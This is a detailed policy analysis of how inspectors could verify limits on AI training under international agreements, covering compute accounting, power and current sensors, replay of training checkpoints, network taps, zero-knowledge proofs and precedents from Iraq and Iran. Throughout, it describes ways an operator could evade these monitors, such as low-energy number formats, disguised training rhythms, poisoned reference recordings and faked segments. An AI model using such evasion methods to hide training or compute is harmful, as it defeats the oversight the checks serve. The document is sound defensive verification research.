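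A facility with 1,024 H100s, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do about 2.65 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors confirm that 20 percent of that capacity was idle and that declared jobs explain another 79 percent, the unexplained 1 percent is 2.65 × 10²² FLOP. That is more than two and a half times the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run. At a site with 100,000 of these chips, 1 percent of a month's capacity is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the level at which they would ban training altogether.

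The 2025 draft sets unusually low limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set numerical limits. The threshold for banning training ranges from 10²⁴ FLOP in the 2025 draft to 10²⁷ in two of the others. A site with 100,000 chips would need almost four months at full speed to reach 10²⁷, so an inspectorate could tolerate very rough accounts of compute use under those two proposals.

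A licensed facility might need better accounts than any of these thresholds imply, because a forbidden experiment can be small. Someone trying out a banned training method might need only 10²¹ FLOP, which 1,024 chips could supply in about 16 minutes. A 1 percent gap in a month's accounts would leave enough compute for 26 such trials.

### Why honest accounts don't balance

Chips rarely reach their peak speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed they achieve is called utilisation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which deals with audits of cloud companies, estimates the compute each customer used by multiplying peak speed by utilisation, active seconds and number of chips. Utilisation is the hardest of these to estimate, because it can be anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent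 (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). About 50 percent is common in training.

A facility that trained a model around the clock for a month at 50 percent utilisation would have used only half its theoretical capacity, so subtracting the declared training from that capacity would leave the other half unexplained. Baker and colleagues discuss one solution, which is to count in chip-hours. Inspectors would estimate the best utilisation the operator could have achieved, work out how many chip-hours the declared job needed at that rate, and treat any extra chip-hours as unexplained.

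Suppose the operator of the 1,024 chips declares a run of 10²⁴ FLOP that took 28 days, which implies about 40 percent utilisation. If the inspectors think 50 percent was possible, the job needed less than 23 days, and the other five or so could have held a hidden run of about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The operator may just have written inefficient code. But if the inspectors accept 40 percent to be fair to honest operators, an operator that secretly reaches 50 percent has those five days for a hidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps for a fee, since a more efficient operator saves money. This would reduce false alarms, but it would also teach a rival country's engineers to train AI more efficiently.

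Recomputation causes a similar problem. Training produces many intermediate results that the chips need again later, and when memory is short it can be quicker to calculate them twice than to store them. If a facility repeats the entire forward pass, the first stage of every training step, it does about a third more operations than the model requires. An operator could claim to be doing this, store the results instead, and use the spare operations for something else. Inspectors could cap the number of repeated operations they accept. Banning repetition entirely would make the accounting simpler but would slow legitimate training considerably.

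A chip's speed also depends on the format of the numbers it multiplies. An Nvidia A100, the model before the H100, has a peak of 19.5 trillion operations a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. The H100 also doubles its speed from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, so the 1 percent gap in the example could hide 5.3 × 10²² operations. Integer operations are not strictly FLOP, which are operations on floating-point numbers, so a licence would have to count them explicitly, as the 2023 American executive order on AI did.

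Some computing time produces nothing. A training run that crashes once a day and loses the half hour of work since its last saved copy wastes about 2 percent of its time, twice the gap in the example. Researchers also reserve servers to find bugs and leave them idle while they read the code. An operator could label a forbidden experiment as lost work or debugging. Inspectors should therefore require the operator to keep records of failed jobs, and should check a sample of those jobs like any other workload. Weather also affects throughput. According to Baker and colleagues, Meta found that its throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day when it trained Llama 3.

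No one has measured σ for a whole AI facility, so 1 percent is an optimistic guess. Some of these errors could easily be ten times as large.

### What a power meter adds

Every operation uses energy, so inspectors could try to estimate a facility's total compute from its electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how well this works against an operator who is trying to cheat. On A100 chips, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 trillionths of a joule for 8-bit integers that were all zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit numbers chosen to use a lot of energy. An operator can do the declared work in a way that uses little energy, let inspectors assume that it used more, and use the difference for hidden work.

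Even if inspectors knew the number format of the declared work, they could not use the meter alone to rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work might use a faster format. This upper limit assumes that everything favors the cheat at once, but a schedule the researchers designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 41 percent. With the tightest extra restrictions, which include re-running the declared work under the conditions observed at the time, the limit fell to 5.9 percent. For a month at the 1,024-chip facility, 5.9 percent is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 16 times the approval level.

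Meters are better at showing what kind of work is going on. When many chips train a model together, they calculate and exchange results in a repeating cycle, which makes the site's power draw rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data centres that claimed to be doing only inference. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs over a full day. In small training tests, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result.

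Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current going into a chip to detect training hidden among declared inference. The method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if every chip at the 1,024-chip facility behaved the same way, inspectors would get about 2,800 false alarms a day. They would therefore have to combine the signals from many chips before acting on any alarm. The method also has to learn what permitted work looks like from a recording. An operator who slips some training into that recording can prevent the method from detecting training later, without causing any alarms, so inspectors would need to supervise the recording closely.

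Both methods would be very useful at an ordinary data centre allowed to do only inference. They help less at a licensed facility, where training is often permitted and the schedule may predict a training rhythm. They could still confirm that supposedly idle chips are idle. A cruder way to confirm this is to cut the power to unused servers and seal the switch. Inspectors could then subtract the hours those servers were off without estimating anything.

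### How large a licensed facility could be

The table gives the largest site at which the unexplained share of a month's compute stays below each of two levels in the 2025 draft. It assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The 3.3 percent row uses the loss that inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of noticing if σ were 1 percent.

| Unexplained share of capacity | Chips, to stay below 10²² FLOP | Chips, to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP |
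|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 3,900 | 390,000 |
| 1 percent | 390 | 39,000 |
| 3.3 percent | 120 | 12,000 |
| 5.9 percent | 65 | 6,500 |

Even these figures are too generous, because an operator can spread a hidden run over several months by saving the half-trained model and resuming later. Over a year, a steady 1 percent gap at a site with 39,000 chips would add up to 12 times the ban level, so the largest acceptable site would fall to about 3,200 chips. The 10,000-chip facility used as an example for staffing and chip counts would be about three times that size.

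A licensed facility should be small, probably a few thousand chips at most, unless inspectors have strong evidence from other sources. This limit would hamper researchers who want to study the most capable systems, but it would also make the inspectors' other tasks easier, since they would have fewer chips to count and fewer jobs to check.

Dividing a larger site into separate accounts might recover some of the lost size. The IAEA divides nuclear plants into zones, and under its rules the size of each zone should depend on how accurately inspectors can measure it. Suppose a site had 100 halls of 1,024 chips, and the error for each hall was 1 percent. If the errors were independent, many would cancel out and the error for the whole site would be only 0.1 percent. But if inspectors had misjudged the achievable utilisation, they would probably have made the same mistake in every hall, and the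 total would still be off by 1 percent. They could still use the separate accounts to decide which hall to visit first.

The accounts would also have to be balanced much more often than nuclear ones. Inspectors have one to three weeks before plutonium oxide could be made into part of a bomb, but a model is ready to use when its training ends. A site with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours, so inspectors relying on a monthly balance could learn of a run weeks after it had finished. Daily accounts seem like a sensible minimum for a small facility, and a large one would need them hourly.

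With a 5 percent false alarm rate, daily accounts would produce about 18 false alarms a year at each facility. That is tolerable if an alarm only prompts a resident inspector to walk over and ask a question, but not if it leads to an accusation at the United Nations. Lyman argues that nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of catching a theft. That argument is even stronger where inspectors are already in the building. If they set the alarm at 1σ, they would get about one false alarm a week and could detect a loss of 2.6σ with 95 percent confidence, compared with 3.3σ at the 5 percent rate.

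### Nothing to measure afterwards

Unlike the nuclear equation, the compute equation has no closing stock. A late or careless nuclear account can be repaired as long as the material still exists. When the books at Tokai's fuel factory failed to balance, the operator eventually cut open the glove boxes and recovered most of the missing plutonium. At the reprocessing plant, inspectors could take new samples from the waste tanks decades after the waste had gone in.

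Chips keep no lasting trace of the computations they run, so if a day's monitoring records are lost, examining the chips later won't show what they did that day. Inspectors can rerun a declared job to confirm that it gives the declared result, but this doesn't show what else the chips did that day. A hidden run may leave behind model weights that inspectors could look for, but the operator can move them to a small drive or delete them after learning what it wanted to know.

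One useful check on compute accounts doesn't depend on old stock. If the declared jobs add up to more computation than the registered chips could have done, either the site has unregistered chips or some of the jobs are fake. An operator that pads its declarations to cover hidden work therefore has to keep the total within the chips' capacity, which is another reason to count the chips accurately.

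Inspectors should assume that chips ran at full capacity during any period without reliable monitoring and record that compute as unaccounted for, even if the monitoring failed for an innocent reason. At a site with 10,000 chips, a three-hour power cut that disabled the monitors but not the servers would add about 10²³ FLOP to the unaccounted total, and counting the chips later could not remove it.

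## Checking that a training run was what the operator declared

Compute accounts subtract only the jobs that inspectors have verified. To verify a training run, inspectors would use a method called replay, in which they repeat small, randomly chosen parts of the run on machines they trust and check that they get the operator's results. Shavit proposed the scheme for AI agreements in 2023, and that year Choi and colleagues developed tests of which data had gone into a model. Several groups built working versions in 2026, mostly for models much smaller than those a licensed facility would study.

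### From commitment to replay

In each step of training, the chips run a batch of data through the model, calculate how to change the weights to reduce its errors, and change them slightly. Anyone with the code, the batch and the weights from before the step can repeat it and should end up with the same new weights.

An operator could invent its records after a training run, so the procedure relies on hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. An operator can therefore give inspectors a hash, which cryptographers call a commitment, without revealing anything about the file, but can't swap the file later without getting caught.

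A check would have five stages.

1. Before the run, the operator commits to the code, the training data, the settings and the starting weights.
2. During the run, the operator regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which training can resume, and commits to it immediately. The work between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. When the run ends, the operator closes the record. A random draw then picks the segments to replay.
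4. The operator hands over the checkpoint, code and data for each chosen segment. Inspectors confirm that these match the hashes, replay the segment on trusted machines and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
5. If the results differ, inspectors replay the segment on a second machine to rule out a hardware fault. Then they look for the first step that differs and ask the operator to explain it.

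The random choice of segments to check has to come after the operator closes the record, because an operator who knew it in advance could run those segments honestly and fake the rest. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) takes its random numbers from a public service that issues new ones on a fixed timetable, so neither side can influence the choice.

Xia and colleagues also explain why a checkpoint needs more than the weights. Training software keeps two running averages for each weight, tracks its place in the data and uses a sequence of random numbers. If a checkpoint leaves any of these out, a replay can come out differently even when the operator is honest. The averages commonly take up four bytes each, so a checkpoint for a model with 200 billion weights needs about 2 terabytes, five times as much as the weights alone.

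### How many segments to replay

The reasoning behind the formula for missing chips works here too. If inspectors replay a share p of the segments, and k segments are false, the chance of catching at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the operator fakes 300 segments and inspectors replay 1 percent of all segments at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of catching the operator, since (0.99)^300 is about 0.05. This holds however long the run is. But if the operator fakes only one segment, the chance is 1 percent.

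How much an operator could do in 300 segments depends on how long the segments are, because each false one frees the chips for something else. The table shows how much work the operator would have to divert before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of noticing, if they replay 1 percent of the segments. It assumes that the 1,024 chips from the compute accounts spend 28 days training a 200-billion-weight model at half their peak speed. A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes.

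| Time between checkpoints | Storage for all checkpoints | Diverted work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8 petabytes | 9.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| 1 minute | 81 petabytes | 9.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 10 seconds | 484 petabytes | 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |

With ten-minute segments, the operator could divert nine times the amount of compute that requires approval under the 2025 draft agreement. Ten-second segments would reduce this to roughly the compute used in one small trial of a banned method, but they would require storing 484 petabytes for a single run, which nobody would do.

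Inspectors could avoid most of the storage by sampling segments during the run. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) suggests that the operator keep the weights from each of the latest 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes for a model with 405 billion weights. An automatic system would then have to sample a step after the operator had committed to it but before the operator deleted it.

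Inspectors need to replay a larger share of short experiments. If a banned trial fills only 20 segments, replaying 1 percent of them gives an 18 percent chance of catching it. Inspectors would have to replay 14 percent for a 95 percent chance. This would be practical because a small experiment takes little computing to repeat. At the 1,024-chip site, replaying 1 percent of everything would keep about ten chips busy, or more if the trusted machines were slower.

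Xia and colleagues tried to catch cheating with fewer replays by concentrating on steps that looked odd. They used a low-compute form of fine-tuning, or further training, that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In 200-step runs on a model with 7 billion weights, they altered some steps and then ranked every step by its reported error and the size of its update. The odd-looking group contained 9 of the 15 steps in which they had changed the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, but only 1 of the 15 steps they had skipped.

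On a smaller model, concentrating checks on odd-looking steps cut the median audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38 percent when the skipped steps all looked normal. The reported savings are somewhat overstated because the researchers set the number of checks knowing where the false steps were. An operator that knew the ranking rule would try to make its false steps look ordinary, so an inspectorate should choose most segments purely at random.

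In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) add a check on the training steps that nobody replays. After every update, their software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the result, which gives a small fingerprint of the model. A false update either changes the fingerprint or has to alter so many weights that a replay would easily reveal it. They tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For a model at the top of that range, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as without the check. Inspectors can also use the records to tell whether a particular document was in the training data, which would help if a licence banned, for example, data on dangerous viruses.

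Liu and Sharma designed their system to stop researchers from exaggerating their results. In its fast version, a program on the trainer's own computer signs the records, and security depends on the trainer being unable to reverse-engineer that program. This is probably good enough for a conference paper. But a government with a capable intelligence service might well be able to reverse-engineer the program, so an inspectorate would want the records signed on its own machine.

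### When honest replays disagree

Computers round numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. AI chips often vary the order to save time, and different chip models use different orders. The weights from two runs of the same code can therefore diverge, and inspectors who required them to be identical would accuse innocent operators.

One solution is to fix the order of the calculations. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reported a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. Larger models are harder because operators often split each layer across several chips. With current software, fixing the order then reduces the communication speed between those chips by 64 to 89 percent.

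The other solution is to accept small differences. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the same training on ten GPUs to measure how far honest results diverge, and set a boundary around the normal range. They compared gradients, the calculated changes to the weights, because small deviations show up more clearly there than in the weights. They then tested several ways of skimping on the training, and an attack designed to stay just inside the boundary while changing the model's behaviour. None of these succeeded against OVIG, although the last attack got past each of three older methods in at least one test. The system increased computation by 14.3 percent, and keeping only every 2,000th checkpoint cut storage by a factor of almost 2,000.

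When Su and colleagues reused a boundary in new conditions, they wrongly rejected 0.055 percent of honest results on average and 1.1 percent in the worst case. If these rates apply to each replayed segment, an inspectorate that replayed 100 segments would find at least one false mismatch in about 5 percent of honest runs on average, and in about two-thirds in the worst case. A single mismatch should therefore lead to another replay and questions.

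To deter cheating, OVIG also requires the training company to put down a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit. This design assumes that companies want to maximise their profit, but a state that wanted a forbidden model would willingly lose the deposit. An AI treaty would therefore need a higher rate of replay than a commercial contract, because it would have to rely more on detection.

### Whose machines do the replaying

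ReplayAudit and OVIG both let the auditor see the model and the data. This is the simplest arrangement because inspectors can use their own computers and read the code they run, but it also lets a rival's inspectors see whatever the facility has discovered.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for checking training while the model stays with the company that trains it. AFTUNE replays chosen parts of the training inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor where the machine's owner cannot alter the program being run. The enclave sends the customer only the result of the check. An enclave has too little memory for a large model, so AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps. It checks blocks separately and also checks that neighbouring blocks fit together.

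This works only if everyone trusts the processor. Jin and colleagues leave attacks on enclaves out of their study, which is reasonable for a customer of a cloud company. Trusting the enclave is a bigger assumption between the United States and China, because each would suspect a chip that the other had designed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues therefore tried to design a monitoring system that doesn't need a processor both sides trust.

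### Work outside the records

Replay can show that a declared segment is genuine, but not what a chip did outside the declared run. An operator might even commit to a training run that never took place while its chips did something else, so inspectors need evidence that the operator doesn't produce.

Network taps could supply some of the evidence. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would sit on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world and hash everything that passes. It would also even out the timing of messages and rewrite spare header fields, since an operator could hide information in either. Simple optical splitters would give each side its own copy of the light in the cable, so that each could check the other's equipment. The inspectorate would receive only hashes. Later it could pick some at random, and the operator would have to produce the original data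 at a secure facility and show that declared work explained it.

If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 such challenges would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them, whatever the total traffic. The device is only a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is very cheap for arms control.

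Taps on the outer cables would not stop a hidden experiment, but they would make it hard to get large results out. They are a good defence against the theft of weights, because 400 gigabytes is a lot to hide in monitored traffic. They are much less useful against a forbidden experiment, because researchers who secretly compare two training methods can report which one worked better in a single bit.

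Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would put taps between the servers inside the data centre. Chips constantly exchange gradients during a large training run, and the taps would record these messages. A replay would have to reproduce the messages as well as the final weights, which would make a training run much harder to fake. But the taps wouldn't record messages between chips inside the same server. A server with eight H100s running at half speed could complete a 10²¹ FLOP trial in about three days without sending anything through the taps.

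Sensors on the power supply can help there. Kimpson's current sensor, discussed earlier as a check on idle chips, is a coil clipped around a chip's power cable. He used it to record 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. He trained his detection software only on the permitted work, idling and inference, so it needed no examples of cheating. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways.

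When Kimpson left idling out of the reference recording, the alarm sounded almost continuously whenever the chip was idle, so an incomplete recording is easy to notice. But if the recording includes secret training, no such alarm would reveal it. A licensed facility would be allowed to do some training, so the monitor would have to tell one training run from another. Inspectors might also have to supervise a new recording whenever the researchers changed their code.

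Inspectors could also wipe the machines' memory between jobs. They would fill it with random data, leaving no room for anything else, and make the machine send the data back as a check. This would stop an operator from carrying a hidden, half-trained model from one gap in the schedule to the next. But when the hardware firm Amodo tried a verified wipe on one rack, it took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched, enough for 250 copies of a 400-gigabyte model. Keeping the storage drives outside the rack might cut the time to less than an hour.

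A facility that trains models can't wipe its memory during a run, because the memory holds the unfinished model. It would have to wait until the run ended. With the present method, a wipe after each twelve-day run would take up about 8 percent of the facility's time.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without showing them why. An operator could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the weights secret. Inspectors would not need a trusted replay machine or a copy of the model. The difficulty has always been the amount of computation needed to generate the proofs.

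The computation needed to prove inference fell sharply in November 2026, when Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve. The operator first commits to a model's weights and can then attach to each answer a proof that it came from those weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists several uses for the prototype, including helping to check compliance with requirements to pace AI development.

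Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. On one H100, it handled about 110 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

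Making a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing the answer. That is far too much to do for every answer, but inspectors could ask for proofs of a sample. Proving one answer in 10,000 would add about 1 percent to the chip time. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the work further by spot-checking parts of the calculation, and it lets companies keep running their models in the usual way. In tests on five models, the method wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million pieces of calculation that had been done honestly.

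Anthropic's team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, to prove that the FlashProve protocol is secure. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the software people run all match. Someone still has to compare them by hand. An inspectorate would want that done before relying on the system, since a small mistake could let an operator prove something false.

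FlashProve proves only inference. Training also involves calculating gradients and changing the weights, and a complete run may repeat these steps hundreds of thousands of times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They think a different design could reduce the operator's extra cost to between 2 and 10 percent. The operator would commit to intermediate results during the run and prove only the pieces that inspectors picked at random.

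No one has built this yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems and estimate that a usable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029 counting from June 2026. Three years may be too pessimistic, given how quickly FlashProve overtook the previous record for inference. But their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving scores, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many of today's leading models use both, so a licensed facility would probably want to study them.

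### Why inference is easier to check

Much of the current research is about showing that chips do only inference. The first stage of AI 2040's Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, depends on this. Data centres would go on serving approved AI models to the public, and inspectors would make sure the centres weren't training new ones. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the plan as a year-by-year scenario up to 2040 in which the United States makes only good choices, with more than a dozen supplements on how to carry it out.

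Plan A combines several of the methods above. Network taps would record traffic into and out of each rack of chips, and trusted machines would replay a sample of it using an approved program and weights. Inspectors would periodically wipe the racks' memory. Engineers would also remove the fast network that connects racks, because training needs it and most inference doesn't.

The remaining connections would need a speed limit. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, a full update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take more than a day to send, while written answers would get through easily. Some training methods exchange updates less often and would lose less time. Little research exists on how well they would work across thousands of racks at such low speeds.

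The AI Futures Project thinks as little as 0.1 percent of the world's AI computing might escape monitoring, if everything goes well. In that case, inspectors only have to slow hidden training at monitored sites a thousandfold, not make it impossible, because an operator would then do better to use the unmonitored chips.

Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a test, which they call compartmentalisation, that would work even if inspectors could not read the operator's code. When a finished model answers a question, anyone can reproduce the answer from the frozen model, a small input and a modest amount of computing. Even an input of a million tokens takes up only about 2 megabytes, while training on a trillion tokens would need about a million times as much data. An operator could try to disguise training as many small jobs, but each job would have to pass on the current state of the model,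 which for one of the largest open models is 10 to 20 terabytes. Inspectors could therefore set limits on the size of each job that permit inference and rule out training.

This is a clever idea for an ordinary data centre, but it does not help at a facility whose licence permits training, because the large inputs, the fast network and the constantly changing weights would all be legitimate there. Inspectors would have to establish which training run took place and whether it followed the declared method.

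Researchers would also change the code every day to fix bugs, adjust settings and try new ideas, whereas an inspectorate can examine one inference program carefully and use it for months. The operator could commit to each new version before using it, so that inspectors would know which code belonged to which segment. If 50 researchers each started five jobs a day, there would be 250 sets of commitments to review daily. The four machine-learning engineers in the staffing sketch would have less than eight minutes for each, even if they did nothing else. Software could highlight the changed lines, and replay could be automatic, but somebody would still have to understand the changes.

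Reinforcement learning also complicates replay, because a model may learn by searching the web, running programs or talking to other models, and these can respond differently the second time. The operator would have to record every response so that inspectors could feed it back during a replay. But the replay would still match if the operator had invented some of the responses, so inspectors would need taps or some other independent record of where they came from.

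### Which checks to build first

The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) listed the division of computing between training and inference, and the origin of training data, among the things that inspectors could verify then or in the near future. Eighteen months later, the tools are still prototypes. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a post on a personal blog, says it is "not settled" that anyone can prove a data centre runs only permitted inference. There is even less evidence that inspectors can verify a training run, which is harder to check.

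The main argument for starting with inference is that it would make a pause on training less disruptive. A pause would affect nearly every large data centre in the participating countries, and most of those data centres do useful work. David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting them down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Tools that verify inference would let the data centres reopen, so governments would be more willing to sign if those tools were closer to ready. Inference is also easier to verify than training, and FlashProve shows that the tools can improve very quickly.

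Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want work on verifying training runs to start now. Every fine-tuned model descends from an original training run, and they argue that if nobody can verify that run, nobody can verify what came after it. Some laws already depend on the size of training runs. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but regulators have to take companies' word for the figures. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also think the tools must exist before treaty negotiations begin. Having them by then would certainly help, but requiring it is probably too strict, since the chemical weapons inspectors worked out many of their methods on the job.

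Inference can also be hard to distinguish from training. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks like ordinary inference. A small hidden site could collect those answers from a monitored data centre and use them to train a model. Plan A's limits on traffic would make this harder, but video and other large files need fast connections, so inspectors could not set the limits very low everywhere.

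For a treaty covering thousands of data centres, it makes sense to build the inference checks first, but a licensed facility needs checks on training from the day it opens. These checks can be simpler because there would be only a few such facilities, with inspectors already inside. The inspectorate could replay training on its own machines with full access to the model. This doesn't require new cryptography, but someone still has to show that replay works on much larger models than the ones in the 2026 tests, and with code that keeps changing.

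The licence could therefore permit only the kinds of training that inspectors have shown they can replay. A new facility might start by fine-tuning models with up to 14 billion weights, the largest that Xia and colleagues reproduced exactly. It could move on to larger models and reinforcement learning after the inspectorate had replayed a trial run of each. This would frustrate operators, but it would also give them a good reason to help improve the inspectors' tools.

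## Judging whether an experiment is within the licence

Suppose inspectors replay samples from two training runs at a licensed facility, and every result matches the operator's records. Each run fine-tuned the same model using 10²¹ FLOP. In the first, researchers taught the model to deceive its users so they could test a lie detector. In the second, they tried a new form of reinforcement learning to see whether the model got better at long-term planning. The operator has accounted for its compute and kept honest records, but the second run may be the kind of work the ban is meant to stop.

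A single project can serve two purposes. A team might train ten deceptive models with slightly different settings, test its lie detector on all of them, and quietly note which settings produced the most capable model. The replay would match regardless of which purpose the team had in mind.

Inspectors can't tell harmless runs from dangerous ones by size. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large models released in 2024. Developers needed less than one server's worth of compute (8 H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP) to come up with around half of them. They then test ideas in bigger runs, because many that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A series of runs comparing two training methods at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP should therefore probably worry inspectors more than one large run with a familiar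 method.

Almost all the work at a licensed facility would be what Scher and colleagues call controlled research. Inspectors would have to notice when a controlled project turned into a banned one. UN inspectors in Iraq and the IAEA in Iran have had to police research that was legal only within set limits.

### Iraq's 150-kilometre limit

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council let Iraq develop missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres and banned longer-range ones, so Iraqi engineers could legally keep designing engines, fuel and guidance systems. Inspectors monitored this work until they left Iraq in December 1998. When they returned in November 2002, they revisited every site they had inspected, recorded what each building was for, and checked the equipment they had tagged. One team tagged air-defence missiles that had come out of maintenance (IAEA log, 2003).

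Iraq declared two new missiles, the Al Samoud 2 and the Al Fatah, which had both flown further than 150 kilometres in tests. The chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, asked Iraq to stop the flights while experts reviewed the designs. According to Aita, in *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*, the experts came from seven countries and met in New York on 11 and 12 February 2003. They also reviewed some related equipment. Blix (2003) reported their findings in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*.

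| Item | What the experts or inspectors found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Al Samoud 2 | Could exceed 150 km, by Iraq's own data | Banned |
| Al Fatah | Iraq's data needed clarifying | Undecided |
| Rebuilt chambers for casting rocket motors | Could make motors for missiles with a much longer range | Banned |
| Stand for testing engines | Could test more powerful engines, but had no known link to banned work | Not banned |
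| 380 imported anti-aircraft missile engines | Iraq said they were for the Al Samoud 2 | Banned if configured for that missile |

Blix ordered Iraq to hand over the missiles, their warheads and engines, and the machinery for making motors, with destruction to begin by 1 March, according to Fox News' *Blix Letter Orders Iraq to Destroy Missiles* (2003). Iraq agreed "in principle" but called the decision unjustified, Reuters reported. It destroyed the first four of an estimated 100 to 120 missiles on the day of the deadline, according to DW's *Iraq Complies with U.N. by Destroying Missiles* (2003). Iraq had destroyed 72 by the time the inspectors had to leave ahead of the American-led invasion, according to UN News' *UN inspectors supervise destruction of more banned Iraqi missiles*.

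The range limit on Iraq's missiles worked well because nobody had to prove what Iraq wanted them for. Experts could work out a missile's range from its design, and specialists from seven countries reached the same answer in two days. No one can yet predict from an AI model's design what it will be able to do, so inspectors would have to test the model after it was built.

Limits on the design itself are cruder but easier to check in advance. In 1994 UN inspectors told Iraq to keep its missiles under 600 millimetres in diameter, but the Al Samoud 2 measured 760. An inspector could have found that violation with a tape measure before the first flight. An AI licence could limit the number of weights in a model, the length of an experiment and the tools a model may use.

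The engine test stand is the harder precedent because it had a legitimate use but would also have been useful to a country that wanted longer-range missiles. A test of how well models do AI research also has two uses. A safety team needs it to confirm that a model is harmless, and someone trying to build a more powerful model would use it to pick the best candidate. Blix left the stand alone because he had no evidence connecting it to banned work, and AI inspectors would often have to do the same.

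### Research limits in the Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme. The agreement, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, let Iran keep developing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, within detailed limits. For ten years, Iran could do research with uranium on only four named types. It could test the IR-5 only as a single machine, and the IR-4 in groups of no more than ten. It had to run all tests with uranium at one pilot plant. For the two most advanced types, welded pipes remixed the enriched and depleted uranium, so testing these machines in groups produced data but no enriched uranium. Each year the IAEA was to confirm that the "nature and scope and scale" of the work matched Iran's declared plan.

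Iran could also design new centrifuges on computers, even at universities. To build a prototype for mechanical testing, it needed approval from the Joint Commission, a committee of the countries in the deal. This was a sensible checkpoint, since a computer model can't enrich uranium and inspectors can see a metal prototype. AI research has no equivalent step, because a small experiment is already a working program and researchers may be able to enlarge it by changing a few settings. A licence could instead require approval whenever researchers move a new method to a run ten times larger.

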